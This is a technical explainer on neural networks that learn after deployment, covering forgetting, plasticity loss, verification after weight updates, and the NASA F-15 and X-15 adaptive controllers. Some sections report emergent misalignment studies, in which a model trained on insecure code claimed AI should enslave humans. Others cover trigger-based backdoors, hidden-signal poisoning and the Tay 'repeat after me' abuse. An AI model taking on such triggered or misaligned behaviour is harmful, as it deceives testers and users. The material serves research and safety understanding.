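The last example has the most influence because each update removes half of the weight's previous value. If the weight moved only a tenth of the way each time, the copies would end nearly the same, at 0.09 and 0.10, but learning would take many more examples. Batches also help, because a system that averaged the errors for both examples before updating would reach 0.25 in either order.

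Suppose a company sells thousands of these devices. Each one gets ten examples, five with a target of 1 and five with a target of 0, in random order. There are 252 possible orders, and each produces a different final weight, from 0.03 to 0.97. The device ends up answering "yes" after 153 of them and "no" after the other 99. Two devices picked at random would disagree almost half the time. Real devices would also see different data, which would make them differ even more.

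In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how the order of training affects networks that predict where nearby road users will go. The networks learned four road layouts one after another: urban merges, highway merges, intersections and roundabouts. The team tried all 24 orders with each of four learning algorithms and ran each combination three times. Order explained 65% to 91% of the variation in both the error on the layout just learned and the change in error on earlier ones.

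However, 90% to 99% of the effect of training order came from which layout the network learned first. A network that started with the urban-merge dataset, which was the smallest, could not learn it properly. After the first stage, order mattered about as much as random variation between repeated runs. A device shipped with a well-trained network should therefore avoid the largest order effect in this study.

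Researchers can also easily mistake chance for an effect of order. Two of the orders differed only in their last two layouts, yet the ranking of the four algorithms under one was the exact reverse of their ranking under the other. Li and colleagues traced both rankings to chance differences on the first layout, which was the same in both orders.

Other tests found stronger effects. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) used 50 random task sequences in each of several domains and reported that final performance depended heavily on the sequence, though much less for some methods than for others. Keeping the old data may remove the effect. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) added new image categories to a network's training while continuing to train it on all the old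 ones. The network's accuracy on a category did not correlate with when that category was added.

### Gains for some users and losses for others

When devices learn from their own users, average results can hide large differences between devices. *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (2022) adapted a shared model to the data on each device. Accuracy on the training data improved on every device, but accuracy on new data fell on 256 of 1,000. A precaution against overfitting (learning the quirks of a few examples) reduced this number only to 193. For some devices, whether the adaptation helped or hurt depended on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training.

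Faster learning can make results vary more from one device to another. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) compared two learning rates on users' own devices. With larger batches, the higher rate produced more large gains and more large losses. In one comparison, the average gain was 1.5 percentage points at the higher rate, which was smaller than the gain at the lower rate. A manufacturer that looked only at the averages would see an improvement at both rates and miss the large losses.

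### Deterministic but hard to foresee

Randomness can add to these differences but isn't necessary, since copies A and B followed a completely deterministic rule. If two digital devices start with the same weights and process the same data in the same order, with no random steps, they end up identical. An engineer with a full log of the data could recalculate every weight. But the log doesn't exist until the device has been in use, so the engineer can use it to explain a failure but not to rule one out beforehand. Even a full log would not be enough for Loihi, which rounds its updates randomly, or for memristor chips, whose weights drift by themselves.

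Deterministic training can also magnify tiny differences. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a partly trained network, changed one very slightly, and then trained both without any randomness. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led the copies to different solutions. The researchers tested this by mixing the weights of the two finished networks. Mixtures of two networks with essentially the same solution work about as well as the originals, but these mixtures worked much worse.

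The sensitivity faded quickly as training went on, and pre-trained networks were far more stable than new ones. This is reassuring for developers whose devices only fine-tune a network trained elsewhere. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and some language models became less stable with more pre-training, so developers can't assume it will make a model more predictable. The gap between the copies' weights did not grow exponentially, as it would in the simplest kind of chaotic system.

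### Catastrophic forgetting

The door device from the first section detects knocks with two weights, 1.2 for loudness at low pitch and −0.5 for loudness at high pitch. Suppose the household buys a vacuum cleaner with a loudness of 0.9 at both pitches. Its score is 1.08 − 0.45 = 0.63, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the device reports a knock. The owner marks this as a mistake, and the device adjusts its weights by gradient descent. Because the two inputs are equal, both weights fall by the same amount, perhaps to 1.1 and −0.6. The vacuum cleaner now scores 0.45, so the device no longer mistakes it for a knock.

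But the muffled knock, with inputs of 0.5 and 0.1, now scores 0.55 − 0.06 = 0.49, and the device misses it. Weights of 1.2 and −0.7 would have handled both sounds correctly, but the update used only the vacuum cleaner's sound, with no check on whether the device would still detect the muffled knock.

Catastrophic forgetting is the same problem on a larger scale. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) gives two direct causes. The gradients for new tasks can conflict with what the old tasks require, and changes to the last layer can shift the boundaries between old categories. Forgetting gets worse as the number of tasks grows, especially if the tasks are very different.

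A network could avoid forgetting by never changing, but then it could not learn either. Researchers call this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma, where stability means keeping old abilities and plasticity means being able to acquire new ones.

### Remedies and their costs

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. If the door device had stored a muffled knock and trained on it after each vacuum-cleaner sound, the two examples together would have pushed its weights towards values that suit both. Replay requires memory to store the examples and energy to train on them again. The stored examples may also be private recordings. The device can still forget anything that nobody thought to store.

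A second remedy protects the weights that matter most to old tasks. Its best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), uses squared gradients to estimate how much a small change to each weight would affect the old outputs, and penalizes changes to that weight accordingly. For the muffled knock, the squared gradients are proportional to the squared inputs, which are 0.25 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second, so changing the first weight carries 25 times the penalty of an equal change to the second. The correction for the vacuum cleaner with the smallest penalty now changes the weights to about 1.19 and −0.69, and the device still detects the muffled knock.

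To use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the device has to store an importance value and an old value for every protected weight, so it needs about three times as much memory. Strong protection also leaves less room for new learning. And EWC needs gradients from backpropagation, which most neuromorphic chips don't support.

Designers can also add new neurons for new tasks and leave the old ones unchanged. CLP-SNN, the object-recognition network on Loihi 2, does this by storing each new example in an unused neuron. The network needs more memory as it learns, and the chip has to reserve neurons in advance because it can't add more. Old abilities can still get worse when new categories compete with old ones, as happened in CLP-SNN.

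### Measuring importance from spike timing

*Gradient-Free Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks via Inter-Spike Interval Regularization* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a neuron's importance without backpropagation. The method, ISI-CV, assumes that a neuron firing at regular intervals has learned something useful about a task. After the network has learned the task, it processes some of the training data again while the chip records when each neuron spikes. A neuron's importance is roughly 1 divided by the coefficient of variation (CV) of the intervals between its spikes, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean.

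A neuron that spikes at steps 2, 6, 10 and 14 has intervals that are all 4, so its coefficient of variation (CV) is 0 and it gets the maximum importance. Another neuron that spikes at steps 1, 2, 3 and 13 has intervals of 1, 1 and 10. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is about 4.2, so the CV is about 1.06 and the importance is low. When the network learns the next task, the penalty for changing the first neuron's weights is much larger than for changing the second's.

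Only the importance estimate is gradient-free, despite the paper's title. The network still learns each task through backpropagation with surrogate gradients, and the protection is a penalty added to the loss that gradient descent reduces. Roy and colleagues argue that any neuromorphic chip could calculate the importance values, since this takes only spike times and simple arithmetic, but they ran all their experiments on an Nvidia GPU. A chip would also need another way to train the weights and apply the penalty.

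The table shows average forgetting in percentage points after five tasks:

| Test | No protection | EWC | ISI-CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two per task | 1.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Digits with pixels rearranged for each task | 5.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Clothing, two types per task | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Digits seen by an event camera, two per task | 23.1 | 31.2 | 22.1 |

ISI-CV almost eliminated forgetting in the first three tests. In the second, however, its accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 92.9% without protection, so it preserved old tasks partly by learning new ones less well. On the event-camera data, which most resemble what a neuromorphic device would process, its advantage over no protection was only one percentage point. That could easily be chance, because results without protection varied by more than five points between the three runs.

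The tests were also easier than real use because the network was always given the identity of the current task. It had a separate output layer for each task, and in three of the tests, for example, it only had to distinguish between two digits. Roy and colleagues suggest that a power plant's operating mode could identify the task. A household robot usually has no such signal.

### Loss of plasticity

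A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Dohare and colleagues showed this with a long series of simple tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of photograph from ImageNet, such as cats and houses. It went through 1,200 training images 250 times, then classified 200 new ones. The next task used a different pair. The researchers tested only the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not affect the results, and the tasks did not get harder on average.

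Early in the series, the best networks classified up to 88% of the new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they learned about as well as a single-layer network, or worse, at every learning rate tested. In a second experiment, a larger network learned 100 categories, five at a time. At first, its earlier training helped. After 40 categories it began to do worse than a network trained from scratch on the same images, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

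The team also tested a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by trial and error. A standard learning algorithm did well until the floor's friction changed, and then got worse with each change. Even when the friction stayed constant, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every attempt.

Many neurons in these networks had stopped responding to nearly all inputs or had become too similar to one another. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that worked best, occasionally resets the least-used neurons to random values. In one network, it reset about one neuron every 200 updates in a layer of 512. Penalizing large weights also helped. With such measures, the networks kept learning throughout the experiments, so loss of plasticity isn't inevitable in neural networks.

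Reaching the 2,000th task took 6 million updates. A device that updated its weights once a minute would take more than 11 years to make that many, but a camera that learned from 30 frames per second would take less than two and a half days. A device that adapts well during a short trial may adapt poorly later, although the number of updates doesn't by itself determine when plasticity declines. Devices that train only their last layer are probably at less risk, because they have no trainable hidden neurons to lose.

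Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) later tested how far the finding applies in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained small language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The two smallest models, with 5 and 12 million weights (not counting those for the vocabulary), began to learn more slowly right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million weights slowed only after the seventh, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens. Earlier training kept helping the largest model, with 314 million weights, for much longer, but eventually it learned more slowly too.

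Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the loss of plasticity by switching tasks abruptly. When they blended each task into the next, networks lost much less. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found some loss when they mixed the languages and never switched, so abrupt changes probably speed up the decline but aren't its only cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can restore much of the lost plasticity. On a deployed device, a higher learning rate would also make each new example change the network more.

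### Feedback loops

Some learning systems influence the data they learn from. Dohare and colleagues point out that this happens in trial-and-error learning even if the environment never changes. A robot that starts to walk differently touches different parts of the floor, and its next training data come from those parts.

A doorbell camera can get stuck in such a loop. Suppose it alerts the owner when its score for "visitor" is at least 0.5, and it learns only from the owner's responses to alerts. Pressing "correct" moves the score for similar images a quarter of the way to 1, and pressing "false alarm" moves it a quarter of the way to 0. Visitors in raincoats score 0.6. If the owner presses "false alarm" for one of them by mistake, the score drops to 0.45. The camera then stops sending alerts for visitors in raincoats, so the owner gets no chance to correct it.

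If the owner had confirmed one raincoat visitor first, the score would have risen to 0.7, and the same mistake would have lowered it only to 0.525. The alerts would have continued, so later answers could have corrected the score. In the one-weight example, new data could always bring the copies closer together again, but here the loop makes an early difference permanent.

Language models that update their weights on text they have written, as Tandon and colleagues' model did, can form a loop too.

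### Microsoft's Tay

Tay is the most famous example of a system that supposedly learned bad behaviour from its users. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter and other services in March 2016. Within a day it had posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Microsoft had promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

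Lee, a Microsoft executive, said a group of users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this one. Fortune (2016) noted that he did not explain what the oversight was.

CNN (2016) reported that Tay would repeat anything if a user told it to "repeat after me", and that people had also found a way to make it agree with hateful statements. According to PCWorld, many people believed that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated and added them to its vocabulary, but Microsoft did not confirm this.

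Tay's "repeat after me" function could have produced some of the worst messages even if the model had been frozen. If Tay did learn, it may have stored phrases in a database without changing any weights. Tay shows that some users will deliberately attack a public system, but it is weak evidence about the effects of online weight updates.

### Emergent misalignment

Controlled experiments with language models provide better evidence that a small amount of training can have wide effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that further training a model on a narrow task could make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and later work.

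The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with 0% before the extra training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

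Training on secure code did not cause this, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the requests explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore think the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code. Several research groups have found internal features of the models that seem to drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so a narrow task that strengthens one of these features could affect all the behaviours it drives.

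Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They also point out that the misalignment rate was 6%, not 20%, on a broader set of 48 questions that the original team had chosen in advance. Other researchers have found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights after training on bad medical or financial advice, so the type of data probably matters as well as model size.

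Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted that it would be enough, because the model they tracked kept improving at its task while misalignment grew. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early often was enough. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, they could stop before misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task. For the largest model, that point came after about 1,000 examples. They found when to stop by testing repeatedly for misalignment during training, and a device that learns continuously would need the same repeated testing.

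Measurements of misalignment are fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measured rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the cut-off for a bad answer. Models with similar overall rates can also misbehave in very different ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on good and bad financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to undo the misalignment and protect the model against later bad training. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

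Still, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the extra training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.

These results imply very little about today's on-chip learning. A network that sorts images into ten categories has no general behaviour to corrupt, so a wrong label can't make it give dangerous medical advice. The label can make it misidentify an object, and the error can spread to similar objects, which is forgetting or interference between categories.

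But training only a few weights would not by itself protect a large language model, because emergent misalignment also occurs with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of low-rank update. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this adapter adds 10,000 trainable numbers to 25 million fixed ones. If a future device used on-chip updates to adapt a capable language model, testing only the new skill could miss a change in the model's other behavior. However, the experiments used thousands of consistently bad examples, so they don't suggest that every small update carries this risk.

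### Poisoned data

Poisoning means deliberately adding harmful examples to the data that a system learns from. To poison a frozen model, an attacker has to reach its training data before release, when developers can still inspect it. If the system learns from its users, any user can supply training data. A high learning rate makes this worse because each harmful example has more effect. In the one-weight example, a single false target moves the weight halfway to the wrong answer.

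Tests may not reveal the damage. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the request contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word, so the models would seem normal to a tester who didn't know the trigger.

Filtering the data can fail too. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. A filter for harmful content would not have flagged those sequences. In a feedback loop, a model's outputs may therefore carry unwanted traits into later training even when they look harmless.

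Some research that Betley and colleagues summarise is more reassuring. In it, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the training examples contained insecure code, and a small amount of harmless training afterwards reduced it. In ordinary use, a single malicious user would supply a much smaller share of the training data, unless the device learned only from that user. But all these experiments used fixed datasets, so they show what bad data can do to a model, not how easily an attacker could poison the data stream of a real product.

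### When a frozen model does worse

A frozen model can't adjust when its surroundings change. If the owners of the door device install a thick door that lets through half as much sound, the knock measures 0.25 and 0.05. With weights of 1.2 and −0.5, the knock scores 0.275, so a frozen device will miss it every time. A device that learns could recover after a few corrections.

The ant-like robot shows the benefit in a harder task. With the better learning algorithms, its performance dropped each time the friction changed, then recovered as it learned to walk on the new surface. A frozen controller could not have relearned. The small car with the Tsinghua memristor chip adapted similarly to brighter scenes.

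Adaptation needs enough good data, however. *Tackling Device Data Distribution Real-time Shift via Prototype-based Parameter Editing* (2025) describes a trade-off for a method that adjusts a shared model to the data on each device. Large changes can make the model unstable and reduce its performance on a device with few relevant samples, but allowing only small changes makes personalisation less effective.

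A frozen model's failures are easier to study and correct, because a thick door makes every copy fail in the same way. Devices that learn may fail less often on average, but each can fail in its own way. Learning in use therefore makes most sense where conditions change faster than a company can retrain and test a new version, as when a robot steps from carpet onto ice, whereas updates are usually soon enough for a door device.

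## What do tests and proofs still guarantee after the weights change?

Test results for a frozen model apply only to the weights it had when tested. If the weights change later, a proof about the model still holds only if it allowed for the change. Engineers can limit how far the weights move, check new weights before using them, or keep a simpler controller ready to take over. NASA used weight limits and a backup controller on an F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight, with mixed results. The X-15, an earlier research aircraft with a simpler adaptive controller, crashed in 1967, killing its pilot.

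### Tests, proofs and safety evaluations

A test set shows how often a network is right on examples like those in the set. If the door device correctly identifies 970 of 1,000 recordings kept out of its training data, its accuracy on similar sounds is probably between 96% and 98%. The test gives little information about sounds unlike any of the recordings.

A formal proof covers every input within a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. But it establishes only the property the engineers wrote down. A proof that a robot arm never exceeds a certain speed doesn't show that the arm picks up the right object.

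A safety evaluation is a search for harmful behaviour. Testers might try to make a language model give dangerous instructions and count how often they succeed. If they never succeed, the behaviour is at least hard to trigger with the methods they tried.

A test result or proof can become outdated when the weights change. GPT-4o, for example, gave no harmful answers to Betley and colleagues' selected questions until they trained it on insecure code. The earlier result was correct for the original weights but did not apply to the retrained model.

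Small weight changes usually have small effects, so old test results can still be a rough guide. Accuracy on a test set doesn't show how much change is too much, but a proof sometimes can.

### How much change a proof can tolerate

Suppose a controller keeps a valve open as long as this score is positive:

score = 0.6a − 0.2b

In normal operation, the sensor readings a and b are each between 0.8 and 1.2. The score is lowest when a is 0.8 and b is 1.2, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. This one calculation proves that the valve stays open for every normal pair of readings.

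Now suppose the controller learns, and each weight may move by up to d in either direction. The lowest possible score becomes

(0.6 − d) × 0.8 − (0.2 + d) × 1.2 = 0.24 − 2d

At d = 0.12 this reaches zero, and the proof no longer guarantees a positive score. If each update can change each weight by 0.01, twelve worst-case updates are enough to reach that point. A controller that learned from 30 samples per second could make them in 0.4 seconds.

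The valve may stay open even after the guarantee is lost. If both numbers in the formula increase by 0.12, to 0.72 and 0.32, the lowest score is still 0.192. An engineer can check this immediately from the new weights, but can't rule out a failure knowing only that twelve updates have taken place.

Engineers can also start from the property they want and work out which weights satisfy it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) describes a method that searches for a region in which every setting of the weights meets a given requirement. If an update would move the weights outside the region, the method moves them back inside. The guarantee doesn't depend on the data or the learning algorithm, so it would hold even if an attacker had poisoned the data. In tests of continual learning and of fine-tuning large models, the method prevented forgetting at least as well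 as methods that offer no guarantee.

Limiting how far the weights can move may block good updates. Suppose the valve controller's weights must stay within 0.11 of their starting values, and an update would lower the first weight from 0.6 to 0.45. The method would set it to 0.49 instead. But the full update would have been safe if the second weight stayed the same, because the lowest score would have been 0.12.

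*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that learn by trial and error. After every gradient step, it moves the weights back into a box the designers certified as safe. The guarantee covers only the task for which they certified the box, so a robot that moves to a new building may meet hazards the proof does not cover.

*SafeAdapt* also criticises an earlier method whose guarantee gets weaker the longer the system runs. If a proof allows a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step and adds up these chances, the total reaches 100% after 1,000 steps, and the proof no longer guarantees anything.

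### Proving a property again

Proofs about larger networks take much more work. Many deep networks use neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. If the inputs can vary enough to switch such a neuron on or off, a verifier (a program that searches for a proof) may have to consider both cases. Twenty such neurons have over a million on/off combinations, and 40 have over a trillion.

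Verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating rough bounds first. They split a case in two only if the bounds are too loose to settle it, and the splits form a tree. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses that tree after an update. Splits that helped with the old weights will probably help with similar new ones, so the verifier starts from a modified version of the old tree. It still has to check the cases with the new weights.

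*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes another approach, in which the original proof covers a range of values for each weight. In the valve example, the lowest possible score is 0.04 when the weights range from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.1 to 0.3, so the controller can make ten updates of 0.01 without a new proof. Wider ranges allow more learning but loosen the bounds, and the proof fails if the ranges are too wide.

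The same paper has a faster method for networks in which only the last layer changes. The verifier can keep its results for the earlier layers and recalculate only those for the last. This would suit much of today's on-chip learning. The Tsinghua memristor chip, for example, changed only the 1,000 weights in its last layer.

Some parts of an old proof can't be reused after the weights change. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that saves combinations of neuron states it has found to be impossible, so that it can skip them later. The verifier reuses them only for new questions about the same fixed network, since new weights could make those combinations possible. The paper also notes that results from related problems suggest a general update may sometimes force a verifier to redo much of its work.

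Even a one-second proof would be too slow for a device that updates its weights 30 times per second, because the device would have made 30 more updates by the time the proof was finished. The device would have to learn in the background and wait for each proof before using new weights, or keep its weights within a region that its makers had certified in advance.

### Proofs about spiking networks

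Spiking networks are harder to verify because their behaviour depends on past spikes. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the progress so far. De Maria and colleagues represented leaky integrate-and-fire neurons as timed automata, which are diagrams of possible states with clocks attached. This let them check behaviours such as steady firing. When the checker finds a case that violates the requirement, a learning method they developed uses that case to adjust the network's parameters.

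Yao and colleagues used contracts to extend verification to neurons that fire with a certain probability. A contract states what a part of the network will do if its inputs meet certain conditions. *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* (2024) covers spiking networks that control machines.

According to the 2026 review, the number of states limits all the earlier approaches. If each neuron's stored value has 256 possible levels, ten neurons have 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, combined states. Giving each neuron one adjustable 8-bit weight increases this to about 10⁴⁸. Verifiers don't need to examine every state separately, but a single Loihi core can hold 1,024 neurons, so a full proof about a chip that is learning seems a long way off.

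### NASA's learning F-15

In early 2006, NASA tested a heavily modified F-15 whose controller learned in flight. The Intelligent Flight Control System project was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. The controller ran on a conventional processor, not a neuromorphic chip. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the system and its results.

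Only a small part of the controller learned. Three networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, had 7, 6 and 10 weights. Each network calculated a weighted sum of signals, such as the pilot's commands and the aircraft's errors, and added the result to the conventional controller's command. The weights could change 80 times per second according to the rule

change = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight) × time step

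G sets the learning speed, and L sets a damping term that pulls each weight back towards zero. If the error keeps the same sign, damping stops a weight from growing once its size reaches the input divided by L. With an input of 0.5 and an L of 0.1, the limit is 5.

The engineers added tighter limits on the weights. They also set dead zones, so that the networks ignored small errors. To size the dead zones, they flew fairly aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and added 20% to the errors they observed.

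*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) explains how NASA prepared a later version for flight. The team listed requirements, tested the software against each one, and had pilots fly it in a simulator. In one of these tests, several yaw weights kept growing even though the simulated aircraft had no fault, but they stayed too small to matter.

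The team also prepared for the worst command a network could give, which was to swing a control surface as far as possible and hold it there. They simulated this failure at half-second intervals during each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If the simulated forces on the airframe exceeded 80% of its design limit, they did not fly that test unless further analysis showed it was safe.

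These simulations revealed a flaw in the first safety monitor, which switched to the conventional controller if the aircraft's motion exceeded any of its fixed limits. In one run, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, or six times normal gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In another, the aircraft rolled unacceptably without reaching the limit for sideways acceleration, so the monitor didn't disconnect the network.

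The team therefore added a monitor that checked the network's commands. Commands could change quickly within a window, but the window could move only slowly. If a command reached the edge of the window, the network stopped learning. If the command stayed there for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controller took over. With this monitor, the same pitch failure produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

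To test the original system in flight, NASA locked one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). With no fault and no learning by the system, their ratings were 2 or 3. With the surface locked and still no learning by the system, one pilot first gave ratings of 6 and 5, but he learned to compensate for the fault himself and rated the handling 3 on a later flight.

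The aircraft generally responded better in pitch when the networks were learning, but the overall ratings did not consistently improve. The other pilot rated roll control 7 in two of his three tests because his corrections and the aircraft's response together caused an oscillation.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes looked for the cause by putting the final weights from each flight into a model and holding them fixed. One pitch weight, which responded to roll commands, had grown to 0.33. This reduced unwanted pitching during a roll but distorted the roll itself. One roll weight could have corrected the problem at −0.50, but it had stayed at −0.15. Even during the oscillation, the roll errors were too small to get past the dead zone, which was meant to prevent too much learning, so the weight did not adapt as needed.

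The pilots may also have influenced the weights, because they unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to compensate for the locked surface, which made pitch and roll errors occur together. In a summary of the project, Bosworth reports that the weights generally moved in the right direction and that the safety monitors disconnected the networks only after very aggressive pilot inputs, so the monitors evidently did not react to the roll oscillation.

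### What stability proofs assume

The F-15 controller came with a proof that its tracking errors and weights would stay bounded, meaning they could not grow without limit. Such proofs usually use Lyapunov's method, in which the designer finds a quantity that combines the errors and the weights, then shows that it never increases under the learning rule.

Consider a system with an error x that grows by itself, at a rate of 2x. The controller applies a correction of −k · x, where k is an adjustable weight, so

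dx/dt = 2x − k · x

The controller doesn't know the number 2. It learns by increasing k at a rate of x². Now define

V = ½x² + ½(k − 3)²

The rate of change of V is x · (2x − k · x) + (k − 3) · x², which equals −x². This is never positive, so V can't increase. If x starts at 1 and k at 0, V starts at 5. The size of x can therefore never exceed √10, or about 3.2, and k can never exceed about 6.2. The error eventually shrinks to zero.

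However, the error in this example first grows to about 2.24, more than twice its starting value, and an aircraft might break up before the error shrinks. The weight settles at about 4.24, not at 3. The proof guarantees that the system becomes stable, but not that the weight reaches any particular value.

The proof also assumes the correction can be as large as needed. Suppose the actuator, the part that moves the control surface, limits the correction to between −1 and 1. When x is 1, the error grows at a rate of 2 and the largest correction can cancel only half of that, so the error keeps growing whatever the controller learns. In this system, no controller can recover once the error reaches 0.5.

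Since x² is never negative, k can only increase, so sensor noise in the measured error would keep increasing it. Dead zones and damping, which the F-15 used, are standard ways to prevent this. A strong correction that arrives late can also make the error worse and start an oscillation.

### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which flew 65 times. It adjusted only the gain for each axis and had no neural network. The gain determined how strongly the control surfaces responded when the aircraft turned faster or slower than it should.

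Raising a controller's gain makes it respond faster, but too high a gain makes the aircraft oscillate. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 controller raised each gain until small oscillations began, then adjusted it to keep them small. This worked well when the aircraft returned from near-vacuum to thicker air, where its control surfaces rapidly became more effective. NASA considered the X-15 with the MH-96 better than the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

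But the control surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. When the gain was high, even a modest command could require faster movement. Large signals could also hide the oscillations the controller was supposed to detect, so that the gain increased when it should have decreased. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch commands had used up all the movement of the tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll.

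On 15 November 1967, the aircraft crashed and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, electrical arcing in an onboard experiment began to disturb the aircraft's systems a minute after launch and continued for almost three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned sideways, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30 and went into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began swinging the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

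Barshi and colleagues conclude that forces from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they also blame events unrelated to the adaptive controller. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experimental equipment that caused the arcing. Ground control kept telling Adams that he was in good shape after he reported malfunctions. He probably misread his main instrument, which was in a rarely used mode. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* likewise says the controller "contributed to" the accident and calls the electrical fault the initiating event.

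Adams was supposed to switch the adaptive controller off when he changed to manual control, and Barshi and colleagues think this would probably have prevented the oscillation. This safeguard relied on a pilot who was already dealing with several malfunctions, whereas the F-15's monitors disconnected its networks automatically.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008) by making one tail surface 80% less effective. With a model of the MH-96 controller, the simulated aircraft drifted off course and went into a spin. With a modern controller that they describe as "provably correct", it completed the flight. They conclude that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with today's controllers.

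That claim goes well beyond their evidence. Their proof accounts for actuator limits, but it assumes that the designer knows those limits and that simplified equations describe the aircraft well enough near certain flight conditions. The simulation also assumed that the sensors measuring the aircraft's rotation were perfect. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, but the real one recovered before the final oscillation.

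In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and found that failures in the electrical, control and instrument systems affected one another and the decisions of the pilot, Adams. A better controller might have prevented the final oscillation, but it would not have fixed the faulty equipment or his display.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Engineers can combine several safeguards:

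| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Cost on a low-power chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing most of the weights | Damage to the fixed layers | Bad learning in the layers that still change | None, and it usually saves energy |
| Limits on each weight | Large or runaway changes | Harmful changes within the limits | A check for each changed weight |
| Simple, verified backup controller | Bad commands, if it takes over in time | Situations from which it can't recover | Extra memory, and perhaps a second processor |
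| Runtime monitor | Outputs or movements outside set limits | Wrong outputs that look normal | Regular checks, even when little else is happening |
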